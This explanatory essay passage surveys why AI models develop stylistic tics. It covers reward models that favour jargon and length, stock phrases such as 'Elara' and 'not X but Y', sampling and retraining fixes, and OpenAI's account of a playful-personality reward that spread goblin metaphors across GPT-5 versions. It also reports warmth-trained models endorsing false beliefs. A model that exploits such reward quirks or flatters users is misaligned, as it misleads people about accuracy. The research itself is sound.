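Votes and ratings usually affect a model's style through a reward model, which may learn something other than what people like. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features separately: length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote answers to 100 questions to exaggerate it, then rewrote the results to remove it. Both versions in each pair were rewrites, so traces of rewriting alone couldn't explain a preference.

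In one pair, the plain answer said that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight. The jargon version said that physical activity "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis".

Three people judged each pair, and the majority's choice differed from the choices of four open reward models in 39.4% of cases. People chose the longer version 33.7% of the time, while the reward models chose it 60.1% of the time. People chose the version with more jargon 20.9% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the reward models.

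The reward models thus showed almost no preference for or against jargon, while people clearly disliked it. The two disagreed on more than half of those pairs. Given those percentages, they would have disagreed on about 49% if their choices had been unrelated, so the reward models' choices on jargon were practically useless for predicting people's. The results for vagueness were as bad, although the human judges there were three of the researchers.

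The reward models matched people's choices most closely on structure, disagreeing in only about 15% of pairs, because both strongly preferred lists. They chose the flattering answer slightly less often than people did. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, general-purpose models used as judges, chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Differences in the tasks and the readers may explain why the human results differ from those of the arenas, where the longer answer tends to win. Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to make an answer longer and change nothing else, so the extra words were mostly padding, whereas a longer answer in an arena often contains more information. They also paid people to compare at most three pairs per feature and to justify each choice in writing. On an open website, some voters may not read both answers carefully and may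 go by length, tone or formatting, as *compar:IA* (2026) acknowledges of the French one.

Part of the reward models' error seems to come from their training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from that data, when only one answer had jargon, it was the preferred answer 54.4% of the time. Jargon may accompany expertise in ordinary answers, and a reward model can learn to favor the jargon itself. The researchers made new training pairs in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature. After training on about 1,000 examples, the reward models chose jargon about 26 percentage points less often, close to the human rate. Average disagreement over the five features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

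All four reward models were trained on the same public preference dataset, and companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders don't know whether the reward models behind ChatGPT or Claude have the same faults. If they do, that would help explain how jargon survives post-training, because a reward model that gives nearly the same score to text with or without jargon would do little to remove it, wherever it came from.

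Replacing reward models with AI judges may not help. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that such judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. But AI judges can closely match voters' preferences. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, a benchmark that relies on an AI judge ranked the ten assistants in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.95. A developer who treats that agreement as proof of quality would repeat any mistakes the voters made.

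### One answer and a daily habit

Each vote compares two answers to one request, but a tic becomes apparent only over many answers from the same model. If a model ends 30% of its answers with the same flourish, someone who reads 30 of its answers a day will see the flourish about nine times. A visitor who casts ten votes on a site with 100 models sees only 20 answers, an average of 0.2 from any particular model, so the flourish may look fresh, or even clever, to nearly every voter.

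A habit that all the leading models share is even harder to detect this way. If both answers contain it, the difference in the formula is zero, so the habit lowers neither model's score, even when a voter is sick of it and has to pick one of the answers anyway.

Zilinskas and colleagues came a little closer to measuring the effect of repeated exposure by comparing votes after a single request with votes after a longer conversation. Controlling for the other features in their formula, a one-standard-deviation increase in bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning after one request, but only 3.1% higher odds after several. The advantage of a varied vocabulary hardly changed. Bold text may impress people less once they have seen more of a model's responses, but users choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups of votes may differ in other ways.

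The other finding suggests the opposite. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site has been turning a tenth of its ordinary chats into comparisons partway through. In these comparisons, models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies had an advantage. Users may like a style they are used to, or may have chosen that company's model because they already liked it. A related model may also be better at continuing the conversation. Arena treats the advantage as a bias and corrects for it, which is sensible for a ranking, but the correction also removes one of the few traces of familiarity in the votes.

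Even these conversations last only minutes or hours, while the people who complained in 2026 had used the same models for weeks. Voters can already be tired of a habit from seeing it elsewhere, as readers who avoided "delve" seem to have been, but only if the habit is already notorious.

Users' votes can explain long answers full of headings, bold text and enthusiasm, like those of the experimental Maverick. They are a poor explanation for the terse jargon of Claudish, because voters tend to choose longer answers and careful readers reject needless jargon. Researchers could test whether people tire of a style they once voted for by randomly assigning each person one model to use for a month, and having them judge the same kind of blind pairs before and after.

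## "Elara" and "not X but Y": stock phrases in stories and essays

A voter who sees one answer can't tell whether its most striking phrase is a habit, but a count over thousands of texts can. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) had gemma-3-12b, a small open model from Google, write 2,000 pieces of fiction from Reddit writing prompts, then compared its wording with human text. The model used the woman's name "Elara" at 85,513 times the human rate, "unsettlingly" at 3,833 times, "shimmered" at 2,882 times, and the phrase "heart hammered ribs" at 1,192 times.

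That phrase looks clipped because the researchers delete function words before counting, so that "her heart hammered against her ribs" and "his heart hammered against his ribs" count as the same phrase. An expression must also appear in answers to at least three different prompts to make a model's list of tics, because otherwise a hero's name repeated throughout one long story could qualify.

### Why a name can score 85,513

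The human baseline for single words was wordfreq, a software library of word frequencies in general English. For phrases, it was a mix of amateur fiction from Reddit and out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg. The ratio for "Elara" is therefore high partly because the model was writing stories, while the baseline includes news and everyday talk, where invented names are rare. The comparison is fairer for "heart hammered ribs", although many Gutenberg books are over a century old and fashions in describing fear may have changed.

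The ratio is so large mostly because people rarely write "Elara". Paech and colleagues don't give the two rates, but the ratio would be about this size if the model wrote the name 855 times per million words and people wrote it once per 100 million. A few novels with a heroine named Elara could double the human rate, which would halve the ratio.

As with "delves", how much more often models use "Elara" depends heavily on the baseline. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) reports that the name occurs 1,221 times per million words in 20,000 stories by four newer models. In fiction from the web it occurs 1.2 times per million words, so the models use it about 1,000 times as often. In 2,700 recent English novels its rate rounds to 0.0, so the ratio is at least 24,000, and infinite if the name never occurs. In the stories used to post-train one of the models, the rate is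 108 and the ratio is 11.

A common expression can't have a very high ratio. If people use a pattern once in 5,000 words, a model with a ratio of 85,513 would have to use it 17 times per word. "Not X but Y" is common in human writing, and Paech and colleagues give a ratio of 6.3 for the models that overuse it. At that ratio, a pattern that people use once in 5,000 words would appear about every 800 words. Plain counts can show overuse more clearly. One version of Mistral Small, a French open model, wrote "eyes never leaving" 102 times in response to 96 prompts.

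### Ordinary words in repeated combinations

*Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (Massaro, 2026) uses Zipf's law to study how much of a text consists of repetition, which a list of overused phrases doesn't show. Zipf's law says that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word in a large text occurs about a tenth as often as the most common one. If frequency is plotted against rank on logarithmic scales, the result is a line with a slope of about −1. A steeper line means that frequency drops off faster, so the most common items take up more of the text. Massaro plotted these lines for single words and for sequences of two, three and four words, using about eight million words each of AI and human text.

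The AI and human curves look very similar for single words but diverge for longer sequences. For four-word sequences, the fitted slope was −0.38 in the AI text and −0.18 in the human text. About 31% of the four-word sequences in the AI text repeated an earlier one, compared with 11% in the human text. "One of the most" occurred 2,787 times in the AI text and 870 times in the human text, a ratio of 3.2.

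Massaro also expected the gap to widen when a program reduced every word to its dictionary form, so that "began to feel" and "begins to feel" counted as the same phrase. The gap hardly changed, which suggests that the models mostly repeat exact strings. Synonyms could still hide some repetition.

So a model can use words in fairly ordinary proportions and still combine them in the same few ways. A study of single words such as "delve" would miss much of this repetition. The size of the effect is uncertain, because Massaro picked the human texts at random instead of matching them to the AI texts by topic. If many of the AI texts answered the same prompts, they would share phrases for that reason alone.

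### The same tics in unrelated models

In early 2025, two models won praise for their fiction: R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the unreleased OpenAI model that wrote Altman's story about Thursday. In *Hydrogen Jukeboxes* (2025), the blogger nostalgebraist listed stylistic tics that both models shared despite coming from different companies. *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, a later essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses the post's idea of the "eyeball kick", a term borrowed from the poet Allen Ginsberg for a flashy move that impresses the reader immediately. Examples from the two models include "emotions dyed and draped over sentences" and a "jar of Sam's laughter". The models crammed their stories with eyeball kicks, though a single one may be charming.

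Models from different companies share these tics, so the cause is unlikely to be specific to one company, such as a single team of raters. The models may have learned from the same text, or one may have learned from text generated by models related to the other. Their developers may also have independently rewarded the same kind of writing, for instance if both relied on raters who skim, as Read suspects.

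The overlap extends well beyond two models. Paech and colleagues listed the 120 most overused words for each of 67 models, and "flickered" was on 98.5% of the lists. "Voice barely whisper" was among the 40 most overused three-word phrases for 68.7% of the models. The lists were most alike within a model family, so habits specific to each developer must matter too.

Hamilton and Mimno have the best evidence about shared text. They gave four models prompts as simple as "Write a story." Three were small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the fourth was OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% and a character named Elias in 26.5%. Claude titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

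Because OLMo 3's training data is public, the researchers could search it for the source of the 11 words. They were rare in the pretraining text. Of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data, only 3,053, under 4%, contained any of them. The share was 3.0% in the example answers, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning material. It was 13.8% among the stories from UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers that various AI models wrote and GPT-4 rated. Developers who train on such collections can unknowingly pass on the habits of another company's models.

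No one yet knows how 4% of the stories came to dominate the output. Hamilton and Mimno note that many of the other stories are fan fiction or contain adult material. They speculate that training steers models away from both, which would leave the lighthouse keeper as one of the few safe characters. Testing this would require retraining the model without the 3,053 stories and checking whether Elias still appears.

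### "Not X but Y" in speeches, answers and papers

A model may overuse "not X but Y" in some genres and not in others. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) had three sizes of Claude write short texts in several genres, and counted how often the pattern appeared per 10,000 words in these and in human texts of the same genres. (Epanorthosis is the classical name for correcting oneself for effect.)

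| Kind of writing | People | Claude | Overuse ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oratory | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 |
| Encyclopaedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Informal answers to questions | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

On these figures, Claude overuses the pattern in speeches and underuses it in informal answers. The samples are small, with 17 to 28 passages from Claude in each genre. Only the gaps for speeches (p = 0.03) and informal answers (p = 0.05) reached the usual threshold for significance. With seven tests, the probability that at least one would reach it by chance is about 30%, and Boggia concedes that neither result would survive a strict correction for multiple tests.

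The counting program also makes more mistakes on human text. Two annotators checked an Italian version on 206 passages. In AI text, 82% of its hits were genuine corrections, but in human text only 17% were, because people use the same words for ordinary contrasts. If the English version has the same error rates, informal answers would contain about 1.4 genuine uses per 10,000 words for people and 1.1 for Claude, so Claude's underuse would nearly disappear. In oratory the gap would grow, to about 2.5 for people and 27 for Claude. This adjustment is rough, since the error rates probably differ by genre and language, but it suggests that the overuse in speeches is the more reliable finding. However, the human speakers include Jefferson and Lincoln, and a modern speechwriter might use the pattern more or less often.

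The Mandarin study *Not X, but When* judged whether each use was needed by checking whether the context made X plausible and whether rejecting X told the reader anything new. For example, saying that the problem is not the processor but the disk helps a user whose program is still slow after a processor upgrade, but the denial is unnecessary if nobody suspected the processor. Of 307 uses by commercial models, 52.8% were correct but unneeded, compared with 33.3% of the human uses. Only four of the 307 were outright defective.

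The human share comes from only 33 uses, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did the labelling, which the researchers then audited. But the models also used the pattern more often. If the share of unneeded uses was similar in all five, such uses were roughly 4 to 15 times as common in their answers as in human text.

Some of the systems that score answers seem to encourage this pattern. Where the contrast wasn't needed, three of five reward models scored "not X, but Y" above "Y, not X" in 68% to 77% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Claude Sonnet 5.5, acting as a judge, preferred the unneeded contrast to a version that only asserted Y, and GPT-6.1-sol had a very slight preference for it. Neither judge's preference depended on whether the context called for the contrast. Training on such scores wouldn't teach a model when the pattern is useful.

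Other forms of the contrast can become more common while "not X but Y" hardly changes. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) compared research papers on language technology from 2019 and 2026. "Rather than" rose from 0.13 to 0.99 uses per 1,000 words, while "not X but Y" rose only from 0.10 to 0.13 and "instead of" became rarer. Recent GPT models, writing papers from the same titles and abstracts, used "rather than" even more often.

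Zamaraeva and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that models used "rather than" more often when instructed to be honest. The requests in UltraFeedback came with randomly chosen instructions, some of which concerned honesty. Perhaps rejecting a stronger claim looks candid. Public preference data also favours the phrase, but that can't fully explain its use, because in Tülu 3, an open model with published training stages, "rather than" was no more frequent after preference training than before.

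### How software removes a stock phrase

The crudest remedy is to stop the model from ever choosing a particular token. But if a model splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", forbidding "cat" to block that word also blocks every other word that starts with the same token. When Paech and colleagues blocked 8,000 expressions this way, gemma's score for writing quality fell from 68 to 28 out of 100.

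Their own program, the Antislop Sampler, lets the model finish the expression and then goes back:

1. The model writes one token at a time, and the sampler checks whether the latest token completes a banned expression.
2. If it does, the sampler returns to the point where the expression began.
3. It multiplies the probability of the expression's first token by 10^(−10*s*), where *s* is a strength between 0 and 1.
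4. It discards all tokens that are much less likely than the best remaining one, and draws a new token from the rest.

Suppose that after "Princess" the model gives "Elara" a probability of 80% and "Nadia" 5%. With *s* = 0.4, the sampler divides the probability of "Elara" by 10,000. "Nadia" is now far more likely than "Elara", and the sampler no longer picks "Elara".

The sampler can also allow a banned word when the prompt requires it. Paech and colleagues give the example of a request for an essay on tapestry weaving, in which "tapestry" has a probability of 99% and the next candidate, "mural", has 0.05%. With *s* = 0.2, the sampler divides the probability of "tapestry" by 100. "Tapestry" is still about 20 times as likely as "mural", which falls below the cutoff of one tenth, so the model writes "tapestry". With *s* = 0.4, the sampler removed 90% of the banned expressions from ordinary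 stories and still allowed them when the prompt required them.

At full strength it removed all of them, and the writing score rose slightly. It also works on sentence patterns, and eliminated "It's not X, it's Y" from the output of another small model. But it slows output, because the model has to keep rewriting. A list of 1,000 expressions cut the rate of output by 69%, and a list of 8,000 cut it by 96%.

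Retraining the model avoids that drawback. Each time the sampler goes back, it records the text so far, the rejected token and some acceptable alternatives. After "Princess", the rejected token might be "Elara" and the alternatives "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". The researchers then train the model to prefer the alternatives at exactly that point.

The training works on logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. If one token's logit is higher than another's by Δ, the token is e^Δ times as likely. For each alternative that leads the rejected token by Δ, the training penalty is

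*w* × log(1 + e^(*m* − Δ))

where *m* is the desired lead. The weight *w* equals (*m* − Δ)/*m*, kept between 0 and 1, so it reaches zero once the alternative has its lead. With the default *m* of 2, the push stops when the alternative is about 7.4 times as likely as the rejected token. Further penalties hold the rest of the vocabulary close to its original scores. These restraints turned out to be essential. When the researchers raised *m* to 16, the training went on pushing, the writing score fell to 20 and the model began to repeat single words.

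With the restraints in place, retraining on a list of 2,000 expressions removed 92% of their occurrences. The writing score rose from 67.8 to 68.9, and vocabulary variety was 101% of its original level. With 8,000 expressions, retraining removed 83%, and variety fell to 95%. Direct preference optimisation, given the same records, removed 81% with the longer list, but the writing score fell to 54.6 and variety to 74%. On Llama 3.3, a larger model, the new method removed only 66%.

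GPT-5 scored the model's writing on criteria including spelling, formatting, coherence, repetition and overall quality. The scores are good evidence that the model still writes coherently, but weak evidence that people would enjoy its stories more.

Banning the pattern is also the wrong goal, because people use it too. Boggia trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a user can switch on or off, to make an open model write plain statements in Italian. It cut "not X but Y" and similar constructions from 75.4 to 1.7 uses per 10,000 words, well below the human rate. In a second test, the adapter at three-quarters strength brought the rate in argumentative essays to 12.3, close to the human rate of about 12. But at quarter strength, the rate in promotional texts rose from 68.5 to 96. These are pilot results from six prompts, so the settings may not work as well for other requests.

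A single line in the prompt telling Claude to write affirmatively and avoid the pattern worked nearly as well. Claude's use of the pattern fell from 56.9 to 17.2 times per 10,000 words in Italian essays and from 39.6 to 10.9 in speeches. The instruction may have worked because it described the pattern precisely.

### What takes the place of a banned phrase

A vaguer instruction can have no effect or make the problem worse. For *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models, including several versions of some models. They measured repetition by the chance that two characters, drawn at random from one model's stories, have the same name. This chance averaged 7.3%.

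When the prompt told the models to avoid clichéd names, repetition rose in 13 of the 20. The average rise of 1.1 percentage points could be due to chance. The researchers suspect that mentioning what to avoid can make it more likely to appear. In one combination of model and settings, the anti-cliché prompt raised the concentration of sentence openings from 32.5% to 53.8%. They report no other such figure for openings, so it is unclear how often the instruction backfires this badly.

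An explicit list of each model's 20 favourite names was more effective against those names, cutting the chance of a match on one from 7.0% to 0.2%. But the chance of a match on a new favourite was 1.4%, higher than under any other method. Gemma, for example, used "Hemlock" 44 times. In German stories, the share of names that occur in a civil register fell from 43% to 9%, because the models had started inventing names. Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this the balloon effect, since squeezing one part of a balloon makes another swell.

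The retrained gemma from Paech and colleagues has the same weakness. It avoids the names on its list, but other names have become more common instead. Retraining also halved the concentration of sentence openings in English but left the most common Spanish opening unchanged.

The balloon effect doesn't always happen. When AI models revised research papers they had written, some added more "X, not Y" contrasts. But Zamaraeva and colleagues found that when a model removed "rather than" from a sentence, it seldom added another contrast there.

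In the most effective method for names, the model wrote the story with placeholders, then proposed five sets of names with a probability for each, a technique similar to the one Zhang and colleagues had used to get more varied answers. A program counted the names already used and rejected any given to 2% or more of the characters. This cut repetition by 95% but used 3.3 times the usual number of tokens. Most of the gain came from asking for several sets, which cut repetition by 89% even when the program ignored past names.

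Readers didn't clearly prefer the result. Three people, one of them an author of the study, compared pairs of stories without knowing which method had produced them. Among pairs where a majority chose a side, they judged the new names more natural in six of eight, but the original stories more creative in seven of ten. Both results could easily be due to chance.

Giving characters new names doesn't make the plots original either. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), annotators read a story and picked which of two others was closer to it. They judged AI stories to be much more alike than human ones, even across model families. Telling the models what to avoid or raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more probable, did little to change this.

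## Goblins in GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5: a tic traced to its reward

Outsiders can count the phrases a model overuses, but finding the cause usually takes training records, which companies seldom make public. OpenAI searched its own records to find out why its models kept putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors, a habit that had become a joke among users. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published on 29 April 2026, traces the habit to a reward meant to make one optional personality more playful.

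### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4

The first clear signs came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check for specific verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI gives no absolute rates, so both words may still have been rare. The company didn't find the figures especially alarming at the time.

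After GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, users complained that "goblin" was turning up in "almost every conversation", as quoted in Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, a commenter suggested that the habit came from engineers, who talk of "gremlins in the machine" when a system has hidden faults. A model that explains messy systems might use such metaphors often because a single word conveys so much.

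The model may well have got the words from engineers' slang, but that doesn't explain why they clustered in one part of ChatGPT. Users could choose a personality for the model, and each personality put a different set of instructions, called a system prompt, before the conversation. The prompt for "Nerdy" described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" who must "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

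Suppose a million responses contain 1,000 mentions. The 25,000 Nerdy responses contain 667 of them, or 26.7 per thousand responses. The other 975,000 contain 333, or 0.34 per thousand. Mentions were about 78 times as frequent under Nerdy as elsewhere, and this ratio doesn't depend on the total.

Some of the gap may reflect who chose Nerdy. Those users may have talked more about fantasy games, and the published shares don't separate goblin metaphors from goblins that were relevant to the conversation. But a change in users' interests is unlikely to explain the growth. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports, from OpenAI's chart, that mentions under Nerdy rose by 3,881% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, to about 40 times their earlier level within a few months. They rose by 737% under a personality called Quirky and by 265% under Friendly, and fell under Efficient and Professional.

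### Comparing answers to the same task

A model that mentions goblins under a playful prompt may just be following the prompt. To find out whether training had strengthened the habit, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to examine answers the model had written during reinforcement learning. Codex compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. Using the same task removes the effect of subject matter.

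The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, it tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures. A reward unaffected by creatures would do so in about half. OpenAI doesn't state how many datasets there were, but the smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with creature answers scoring higher in 16. Chance alone would produce 16 or more out of 21 only about 1% of the time. A search through many rewards will turn up a few odd ones by chance, but the traffic figures had already made this one suspect.

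The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the word. Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways, and the reward may have responded to that playfulness. Bharadwaj and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by rewriting answers to change one feature at a time. OpenAI could have replaced "goblin" with "fault" and scored the answers again, but it reports no such test.

Reinforcement learning strengthens an answer as a whole, so it makes "goblin" more likely even if the reward was really for the joke around it. Suppose a model writes eight answers to one question, and the two with goblins score 0.8 while the other six score 0.6. The average is 0.65. In a common form of the method, training then raises the probability of every token in the two goblin answers, including "goblin", because they scored above the average, and lowers the probability of the tokens in the other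 six.

It is less clear why the Nerdy reward favoured goblins. OpenAI doesn't say how it built the reward, which could have been a model trained on people's choices or a model applying written criteria. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post written before OpenAI's explanation, collected guesses from social media. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that a couple of human raters had liked goblin imagery and that training had exaggerated their feedback. OpenAI did find an exaggerated preference, but its account doesn't mention raters.

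### How the goblins reached other users

A third of the mentions came from responses without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI tracked the rate of creature words during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. As mentions increased with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. The reward applied only with the prompt, so OpenAI concludes that the habit had transferred to responses without it.

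The habit could spread beyond Nerdy because Nerdy was not a separate model. The same network writes all the answers, and it reads the Nerdy prompt as more text. Suppose training adds the same amount, Δ, to the logit of "goblin" with and without the prompt. For a rare word, that multiplies the probability by about e^Δ in both cases. If Δ is 1.4, the multiple is about 4, so a rate of 20 per 10,000 answers under Nerdy would become 80, and a rate of 0.25 elsewhere would become 1. Nerdy's users would still see goblins 80 times as often as everyone else, although the rate had quadrupled for both groups. The essay *the goblins are the paperclips* says the reward "leaked", which implies a barrier between personalities that never existed.

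In the finished models, mentions rose about 40-fold under Nerdy from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, but less than fourfold under Friendly, and they fell under two other personalities. So the equal growth that OpenAI saw in training didn't carry over to every setting in the product. Both results can be right, because one comes from real use and the other from training. A prompt that asks for a professional tone may also suppress a habit the network has learned.

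Other experiments have found that training can have effects well outside its target. Wu and colleagues describe one that trained five models to sound warmer. The warmer models' error rates on consequential tasks were 10 to 30 percentage points higher, and they endorsed false beliefs more often, though their scores on standard benchmarks held up. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, used reinforcement learning to reward good traits, such as truthfulness, in a small open model from OpenAI. The traits also improved in areas the training hadn't covered, but the same method had much weaker effects on other models. These experiments make the spread of "goblin" more plausible, but they don't show how far a word will usually spread, because they concern behaviour rather than vocabulary.

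### When a model's answers become its lessons

OpenAI also describes a loop that can amplify a tic:

1. A reward favours playful answers.
2. Some of the favoured answers happen to contain "goblin".
3. The model starts using the word more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. Developers reuse some of these answers as examples for further training.
5. The model learns the word from the examples and uses it even more readily.

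A model that learns from a fair sample of its own answers should use "goblin" about as often as before. The increase comes from how developers select the answers used for training. Suppose one answer in 10,000 mentions a goblin, and developers are 1.5 times as likely to keep such an answer as any other. About 1.5 in 10,000 of the training examples then mention one. If each new model matches its examples and developers select in the same way every time, the rate after five rounds is about 7.6 in 10,000. Any filter that keeps more of the lively answers could have this effect, even without the Nerdy reward.

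Reusing a model's answers as training data can also spread a tic beyond its original setting. If developers kept a Nerdy answer that mentioned goblins but dropped the Nerdy prompt, the model would learn to mention goblins in reply to an ordinary request. OpenAI doesn't say whether this happened.

OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin" among the answers used to train GPT-5.5. The search also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The feedback loop could therefore have strengthened the habit, but how much is unknown, because OpenAI reports neither the number of such examples nor a comparison with a model trained without them.

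### The remedies, and why GPT-5.5 kept the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. Total mentions would have fallen by about two thirds if Nerdy's former users then saw goblins only as often as everyone else. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data.

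GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never offered users a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI excluded Nerdy responses from the comparison. The habit could have come from the example answers, rewards in GPT-5.5's own training, or both.

Employees who tested GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt. It forbids any talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query" (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to Gizmodo, the ban appears twice. OpenAI later published a command that lets users remove it.

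PC Gamer calls the instruction a "band aid solution" that leaves the root cause alone. That is fair for GPT-5.5, because a prompt doesn't change the network. For later models, OpenAI changed the training. But a crude word filter would also throw out fairy tales and legitimate mentions of frogs, and filtering only deals with tics that someone has already spotted. Wu and colleagues note that in September 2026 OpenAI was still addressing stock terms and awkward phrasing in two GPT-6 models, with before-and-after examples but no overall rate.

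The voting site Arena provided some outside evidence that the increase in goblins was real when it plotted creature words in its own traffic, where no instruction suppressed them, and found the same rise. But *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes about an hour spent trying to get the GPT models to mention goblins, and GPT-5.5 never did, even when asked ten questions about fantasy and adventure. Asked for its favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n", GPT-5.5 chose "garden" nine times out of ten, while GPT-5.2 had chosen "goblin" eight times.

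The writer took this as evidence against human feedback as the cause, and leaned towards coding personas as an occasional trigger. The test was too small to be strong evidence about feedback. If 1% of answers contained a goblin, ten tries would turn up none about 90% of the time. The goblins also appeared in metaphors, and a one-word reply has no room for one. One commenter had asked ChatGPT for a wry sense of humour and told it that they liked the goblins, which then appeared every other turn. To measure a tic, researchers evidently need to use the kinds of request that produce it.

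### Other tics and other companies

OpenAI's investigation is strong evidence that a reward for a playful manner can make one word much more common, even in replies to people who never asked for playfulness. It doesn't support Friedman's claim that training on code flattens a model's style, because this tic came from an attempt to give the model more personality. It also doesn't show that GPT-5.4 wrote worse in general. A goblin metaphor is usually easy to understand, and OpenAI says some people found the habit delightful and others annoying.

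Rewards could also have spread other words that chat models overuse. A reward for scholarly prose might explain "delve", and the policy researcher Miles Brundage has compared Claude's vocabulary with GPT's goblins. But these habits could have other causes, and finding them would take a similar search through the rewards used to train those models.

A model that can learn a tic from its own old answers could presumably learn one from another company's model. Training one model on another's output is called distillation, and users often suspect it when two models sound alike. For example, *Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?* (cmart, 2026) asserts that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shares Claude's voice because its developers distilled it from Claude. The post offers no counts and no evidence about K3's training data. Some users also attribute the odd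 wording of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to distillation, an explanation Wu and colleagues call speculative.

Shared phrasing is weak evidence that one model learned from another, because a word that nearly every model overuses, such as "flickered", doesn't show which model it came from. A convincing test would be to train two copies of one base model, one on Claude's answers and the other on people's answers to the same requests, and count the phrases Claude overuses in what each copy writes. Hamilton and Mimno's search of OLMo 3's training data shows only that OLMo could have learned stock words from other developers' models.

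## GPT-5.2 and Claude after Opus 4.6: declines acknowledged inside the companies

OpenAI could explain the goblins because it searched its training records for a few words. Complaints that a model's prose has become hard to read are much broader, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a similar search for their cause. But in 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and an engineer at Anthropic each conceded that particular models wrote worse than earlier ones, and both gave reasons involving training for code and mathematics. Altman said OpenAI had neglected writing, while the engineer said training had taught Claude to write in a way that people find hard to follow.

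### Altman's admission

At a town hall for developers in January 2026, someone asked Altman about complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. According to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*, he replied, "I think we just screwed that up." He said OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another". He said later versions of GPT-5 would "hopefully" write much better than GPT-4.5, but gave no date.

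Altman can see OpenAI's internal tests and has no obvious reason to criticize the company's product, so his statement is good evidence that OpenAI was unhappy with GPT-5.2's prose. It is weaker evidence of how much the prose had declined, or why, because he was answering a question about users' impressions and cited no scores or blind comparisons of the two models' writing.

The comparison also skips GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which came between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 in February 2025, saying that talking to it "feels more natural" and recommending it for improving writing. The GPT-5.2 announcement focused on spreadsheets, presentations and code. Any decline in the prose may have come with GPT-5, before OpenAI made the choices about GPT-5.2 that Altman described. Testing his explanation would also require comparing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.1.

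GPT-4.5 was an unusual model. In Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helps to train the open Olmo models, writes that by all reports it was "a rather light fine-tune", meaning that OpenAI did relatively little post-training on it, and that its prose was slightly better. OpenAI withdrew it soon after launch because it was too slow and cost too much to run. Slow, expensive models are usually large, so its size may have helped its prose. The light post-training may have helped too, by leaving more of the base model's range intact. If so, OpenAI may have done less work on the model that wrote better, which makes it a little misleading to say that GPT-5.2 wrote worse because OpenAI spent its effort elsewhere.

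### Why prose is harder to reward than code

Lambert believes a company could train a language model to be a great writer, but that doing so would go against much of how companies train models now. Part of the difficulty is that no program can check a paragraph the way it can check code.

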